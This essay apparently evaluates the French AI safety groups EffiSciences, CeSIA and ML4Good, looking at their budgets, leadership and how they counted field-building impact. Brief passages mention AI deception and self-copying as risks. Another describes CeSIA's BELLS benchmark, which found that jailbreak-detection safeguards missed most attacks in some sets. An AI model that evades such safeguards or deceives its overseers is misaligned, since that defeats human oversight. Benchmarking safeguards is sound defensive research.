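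The unit marked some risks, including autonomous hacking and deception, as future ones to distinguish them from problems that AI systems already caused. It did not rank the risks within each category. The unit acknowledged that the categories overlap for systems that optimise a flawed measure of success. For example, a recommendation system that maximises viewing time is a badly specified product, but it can also affect a whole society.

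The unit covered bias and loss of control in one document, following its strategy of treating AI ethics and AI safety as complementary. It saw ethics as the question of which values AI systems should have, alignment as how to control the systems whatever their values, and governance as how societies should adopt the solutions.

### From the 2023 roadmap to CeSIA

For the year after June 2023, Dana and colleagues planned to offer research internships, look into opening an AI safety lab at a top university in Paris, do more on governance, and talk to the media about AI risk. They were already writing a textbook. Most of the work that followed happened under CeSIA.

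The media plan made the most progress. By June 2023, EffiSciences had appeared in the French media to discuss its general approach, but had not yet had a chance to discuss AI risk in depth. By December 2024, CeSIA had published an op-ed with the support of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and had worked with nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos got more than three million views in a month, a large audience for the subject in French.

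CeSIA went well beyond the roadmap by taking up the policy work that the unit had meant to leave to others. By December 2024 it was contributing to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, advising the French government on a national body to evaluate AI, and holding round tables with regulators and companies such as Mistral AI.

Segerie's own posts moved in the same direction. In October 2023, he was publishing chapters on technical methods for a textbook that became the *AI Safety Atlas*. By spring 2024, he was asking what kind of AI accident would persuade the world to act, and whether researchers were neglecting the danger of AI systems that copy themselves.

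The university lab does not seem to have been set up, but CeSIA began its own technical research. Its main project in 2024 was BELLS, a benchmark for language model safeguards, such as filters meant to catch jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions). Every safeguard CeSIA tested did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks, with detection rates below 34.2%. CeSIA presented the benchmark at a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference. This was a stronger research result than the unit had in June 2023.

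The internships are the least well documented. CeSIA set aside money for research grants and internships in its first budget, but did not mention an internship programme in its December 2024 announcement.

### CeSIA's first team and budget

CeSIA said in an appeal on Manifund that EffiSciences had established it in May 2024, but in its December announcement it gave the date as March. Perhaps the team began work in March and launched publicly in May. CeSIA was at first legally part of EffiSciences, and Florent Berthet told a would-be donor to give to EffiSciences until the team could register a separate non-profit.

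Much of CeSIA's leadership came from EffiSciences. Segerie became executive director, Berthet head of operations, and Manuel Bimich, an early member of the AI unit, head of strategy. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director. Alexandre Variengien, the head of research, had co-written a well-known paper tracing how a small language model predicts which name comes next in a sentence. Segerie had written a post, with feedback from Variengien, that used this paper as an example of interpretability work he could not see helping to address deception.

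The budget for the first twelve months came to $338,000:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salaries for the equivalent of six full-time staff | $212,000 |
| Research grants and internships | $50,000 |
| Talks, round tables and workshops | $24,000 |
| Offices, equipment, transport and other general expenses | $52,000 |

CeSIA had already raised $150,000 of this. The salaries work out at about $35,000 per full-time position.

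Nanda, whose list Segerie had criticised the year before, asked on the appeal page why such a small, new organisation was attempting advocacy, research and field-building at once, and whether it worried about being spread too thin. Berthet agreed that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work, but for the moment he wanted to try several approaches and see which had the most effect. He argued that the activities supported one another, because courses brought in volunteers and technical projects helped it gain access to public institutions. CeSIA also had more than 15 dedicated volunteers.

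His answer was convincing on field-building, which the team had been doing for two years, but weaker on policy, where CeSIA had not begun any advocacy and was still recruiting someone to lead it. By December 2024 CeSIA had grown to eight employees and three freelancers, and was still working on governance, research, teaching and public outreach. It said again that it might narrow its focus.

### CeSIA and EffiSciences since then

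ML4Good became a separate organisation, and by spring 2026 Segerie was leading a team of seven whose three areas of work all concerned governance. He remains executive director, teaches the Turing Seminar and is scientific director of the *AI Safety Atlas*.

Segerie's most prominent project has been the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on limits that AI must not cross, published in September 2025. According to his CV, the more than 200 signatories include 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. In February 2026 he was still holding workshops with officials on how to define the limits. He also has a role at the EU's AI Office from 2026 to 2028, evaluating the risk that AI systems manipulate people, in a consortium that includes Apart Research.

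EffiSciences has continued to work on biological risks. In March 2025 it ran its first biosecurity bootcamp, modelled on ML4Good, for 14 participants over six days. It first reported that 11 of them had completed a project, then corrected the figure to nine in October 2025. It had material ready for further camps in 2026 in Latin America, the UK and French-speaking Africa.

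## How the unit counted its results and how far the count holds

By June 2023 the unit had reached 700 students, and Dana and colleagues counted 43 people who had become highly engaged. They converted that count into 23 "counterfactual full-time equivalents", the measure they used to compare programmes.

### The arithmetic

An ordinary full-time equivalent measures hours, so two people working half-time make one. The counterfactual version subtracts the time those people would have spent on the work anyway. Suppose a student will spend half of each week on AI safety for the next few months. The unit can claim 0.5 if the student would otherwise have spent no time on it, but only 0.25 if the student would have spent a quarter of each week on it regardless.

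Dana and colleagues use ML4Good as an example to explain the measure. They credit the two French camps with 7.4 equivalents, or 3.7 per camp, and describe this as 3.7 new full-time people starting work after each one. That is misleading, because 16 participants became highly engaged, about eight per camp, and each counts for a little under half an equivalent on average. Many of them were presumably working part-time or would have done some of the work anyway.

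The total of 23 is also ambiguous. Under the definition, it should include only the extra work, but Dana and colleagues also describe it as the time the 43 people spend working, which sounds like all of their work. They do not explain how they estimated anyone's hours, or how much they subtracted for what the person would have done without the unit.

ML4Good and the two educational hackathons account for at most 19 of the 43 people, so at least 24 came from elsewhere. Some of those 24 were the unit's founders and volunteers, who have a separate row in the results table. Counting them is fair when measuring what difference the unit made, but a group that copied the ML4Good camp would not get the same benefit from it.

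The founders may also explain why the post's summary gives 30, not 43, as the number of students already turning towards careers in AI safety research or field-building. The founders and volunteers were not among the students the unit reached, so they could account for part of the difference. People who were studying or blogging but had not yet chosen a career could account for another part. For students changing careers, 30 is the safer figure, about 4% of the 700.

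The figure of 700 people reached is also imprecise. It includes anyone who sat through a single talk, and the attendance figures for the individual programmes add up to only 541, even with people counted again for each programme they attended. The rest presumably came from smaller events and the Apart Research hackathons, which have no attendance figure.

### Results by programme

Dana and colleagues report a different kind of outcome for almost every programme:

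| Programme | Attendance | Reported outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 36 | 16 highly engaged | 44% |
| Educational hackathons | About 150 | 3 highly engaged | 2% |
| Turing Seminar | 40 | 5 looking to learn more; 2 due to teach the course | 13% looking to learn more |
| Student talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact | 4% |
| Training days | 45 | No figure | – |
| Apart Research hackathons | No figure | 3 prizes | – |
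| Lovelace groups | 20 | No figure; the groups worked poorly | – |

Only ML4Good and the educational hackathons have figures for the same outcome. The five seminar students were "looking to upskill", which is an intention, whereas the unit expected a highly engaged person to be acting already. The two future teachers probably qualified, since the unit's definition included running courses. Being in contact with the unit shows less engagement than planning to upskill or running a course.

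The gap between 44% and 2% is too large to be chance, but much of it probably reflects who attended each event. A student could join the hackathon for the programming, while the camp took people willing to spend ten days on AI safety. A student who heard a talk, liked the training day and then went to a camp would also improve the camp's figures, even if they had been persuaded mostly by the talk. Dana and colleagues do not say how they divided the credit in such cases, so their figures are a poor guide to which programmes another group could safely skip.

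Each highly engaged person cost about twice as much through the hackathons as through ML4Good, although the hackathons' success rate was more than twenty times lower. At about €900 a participant, the two ML4Good camps cost some €32,000, or roughly €2,000 for each highly engaged person and €4,400 for each full-time equivalent. The hackathons cost about €12,000 and produced three highly engaged people, or €4,000 each. With so few people, the hackathon figure is fragile, since one more would have lowered it to €3,000 and one fewer would have raised it to €6,000.

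These sums probably leave out a large part of the real cost. The unit relied on volunteers, so a group that had to pay its teachers and organisers would spend more per recruit, and the difference would be greatest for programmes that needed the most preparation.

### What would have happened anyway

The unit estimated its own effect while it was asking for money. It may have been honest and careful, but it had nothing to check the estimate against. It did not report how many participants were already working on AI safety when they arrived, or what happened to similar people who did not take part.

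Counting how many people already worked in the field at the start can change the result a great deal. In 2022 the organisers of the reading course later called AI Safety Fundamentals, which was the basis for much of the unit's syllabus, offered places to 342 people. They judged from the application forms that 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, after an alumni survey and a search of public profiles, they counted 123 who were doing so roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

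Only 20 of those 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. The organisers, who now run the course as BlueDot Impact, thought most of those 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had already hoped to enter the field, and BlueDot claimed to have helped them enter it sooner or do better work. The course's result is therefore 123, 105 or about 20 people, depending on who is counted. At £440 a student, the cost per person counted ranges from about £1,200 to £7,500.

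The unit made some allowance for this by counting 16 engaged participants as 7.4 equivalents, but part of that reduction must reflect part-time work. The unit also had more reason than BlueDot to claim a large effect, because it mostly reached students who were new to the subject, while BlueDot's course was open to people who had found it for themselves.

The short time frame, by contrast, can make the count overstate the unit's long-term effect. The metric covers only "the coming months", so it treats a person who would have started working on AI safety a year later the same as one who would never have started, since neither would otherwise have done the work in those months. Bringing someone in a year early adds a year of work rather than a whole career, though that year still has value, especially to people who expect dangerous AI soon.

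The metric was also a forecast, because some of the 43 were studying or writing blog posts, and Dana and colleagues could not yet know how many would go on to do research or policy work. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, used a stricter definition and estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor, so it would probably produce more researchers than a ten-day introduction does. The 44% at ML4Good is probably higher mainly because being highly engaged is easier than being a researcher.

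Even a new researcher may not add to the total amount of research. If a student from ML4Good wins an internship that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had, the field gains nothing from that placement. This is a serious problem for the unit's count, because Dana and colleagues report a shortage of internships, and their metric includes the student's placement but leaves out the effect on the applicant who missed out. It is less of a problem for people who started groups or taught courses, since they were not competing for a fixed number of places.

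Dana and colleagues attach two caveats to the figures. Some programmes had benefits that the metric left out, and the totals would have been higher if they had included camps that the unit helped others to run. Both caveats imply that the estimate is too low rather than too high.

### The 2026 audit and the case for a comparison group

The unit's reporting was not unusual for the field. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot but not ML4Good, and found that none had published a comparison group. Two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one had published its full cost per outcome.

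The unit's 2023 account looks fairly open compared with those of some of these programmes. The unit defined "highly engaged", gave attendance figures for most events and admitted which of its programmes had failed. BlueDot, which had far more money, advertised that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates.

The auditor proposed a cheap remedy, which is to compare applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it. Most programmes score their applicants and reject the majority, and the people on either side of the cut-off should be very similar. If the accepted group is much more likely to be working in AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably made the difference. An evaluator could find most of the outcomes on public profiles. A single camp of 20 is too small for this comparison,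 but several programmes could pool their data, and ML4Good has plenty of rejected applicants to follow.

Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants to such programmes, including ML4Good's, objected that the comparison would miss what mattered, because the three best participants often had more impact than the other twelve combined and no rejected applicant resembled them. Another reader similarly worried that one or two people might account for much of a programme's impact. The auditor replied to the second reader that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to have entered the field without help, so a programme might make the most difference to people near the cut-off.

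Both points are plausible, and they create a problem for the unit. It advised concentrating on a very few exceptional people, but these people are the hardest to find a comparison for, and the claim to have changed their careers is the weakest.

### Later claims

In its 2024 appeal, CeSIA said the team had reached more than 1,000 students in two years and oriented more than 30 people towards AI safety careers. The first number had grown by about 300 since June 2023, but the second had barely changed. CeSIA had probably reused the old figure, since it referred donors to the 2023 post for details. If it had recounted, the result would be disappointing for a second year of work.

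Segerie makes a much bigger claim in his 2026 CV, where he credits CeSIA and ML4Good with moving "hundreds" of professionals into AI safety careers and lists the EU AI Office and Mistral among alumni's current employers. He doesn't explain how he reached that number, and most of the camps behind the claim took place after ML4Good had left EffiSciences. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact*, a results page for CeSIA's textbook, puts the book's readership at about 100 ENS students and 250 ML4Good participants a year, but these figures don't measure how many readers went on to AI safety careers.

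ML4Good has since published its own assessment. Its programme director, who posts as Jack S, said the 2026 audit had prompted the organisation to release it, and that it had previously been used in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate, a full cost per outcome and some caveats, and ML4Good set its measures of success before surveying its alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, though ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

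In a comment on the results, posted under the name Charbel Raphael, Segerie reported that about 186 of the 340 alumni covered now worked in AI safety. By the participants' own estimates, about half of this work would not be happening without ML4Good. That is the work of roughly 93 people, so the claim of "hundreds" of career changes is hard to justify unless CeSIA's other activities account for many more. Alumni had also founded at least 12 communities, including one in Buenos Aires with over 350 members.

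Segerie thought the later numbers were similar to those from the first camps, and on a rough calculation he is right. The 2023 figures come to about 0.21 equivalents per participant, and the later ones to about 0.27. This makes the original estimate more believable, because the later assessment was based on what people were doing rather than what they seemed likely to do. But both figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without the camps. The unit made those guesses itself in 2023. The later assessment relied on participants' guesses, and they may overstate the camp's influence on them, given that 98% would recommend it.

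ML4Good later put the cost at about £9,000 per counterfactual equivalent, more than double the €4,400 implied by the unit's earlier figures. Much of the increase probably comes from including staff time, which the early calculations left out.

Segerie, who disclosed that he had co-founded ML4Good, was surprised that the results had held up. He had expected the first camps to be exceptional because they drew on promising people who had "accumulated for years". If these people had been interested for years without starting, the early camps may have been what they needed, but people who are already interested are also the most likely to start on their own.

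### The unit's lessons for field-builders

Dana and colleagues mainly concluded that kickstarting matters at least as much as upskilling. Their figures cannot confirm this, because the team recorded whether people became active but did not measure what they had learned. ML4Good trainees at first spent about seven hours a day coding. If the conclusion is right, a camp with much less coding might have led just as many people to become active. ML4Good's later governance camps would make a natural comparison.

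Their advice to look for a few exceptional people assumes that organisers can recognise them early, and the evidence for this is mixed. A senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers and found that the two who had done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". But the person who had rated ML4Good applicants could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those accepted finishing in the top tenth. Organisers can probably rule out weak candidates more reliably than they can identify exceptional ones.

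Dana and colleagues also told field-builders to improve their own skills, partly because students listen more to skilled people, and to attend experienced organisers' events to learn from them. They recommended giving newcomers a small research project or some other real task after an event, instead of vague further study. But the Lovelace groups had projects and still fell apart, so a project without regular supervision is evidently not enough.

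Because internships were scarce, they recommended that groups create their own openings, though the shortage could equally have been a reason to train fewer people. Dana came closer to that view in a later online discussion about bringing physicists into alignment research. He wrote that most of the people the group had found who wanted to work on the problem were already motivated, and that recruiting them could still be a mistake if it saturated the field. Saturation has become a more pressing worry since 2023. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone, while the field lacked senior mentors and experienced managers.

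Dana added that EffiSciences and CeSIA had found no doctoral students to work on alignment, but had not looked for any. Doctoral students already have research training and a supervisor, the two things the unit's undergraduates and master's students found hardest to get.
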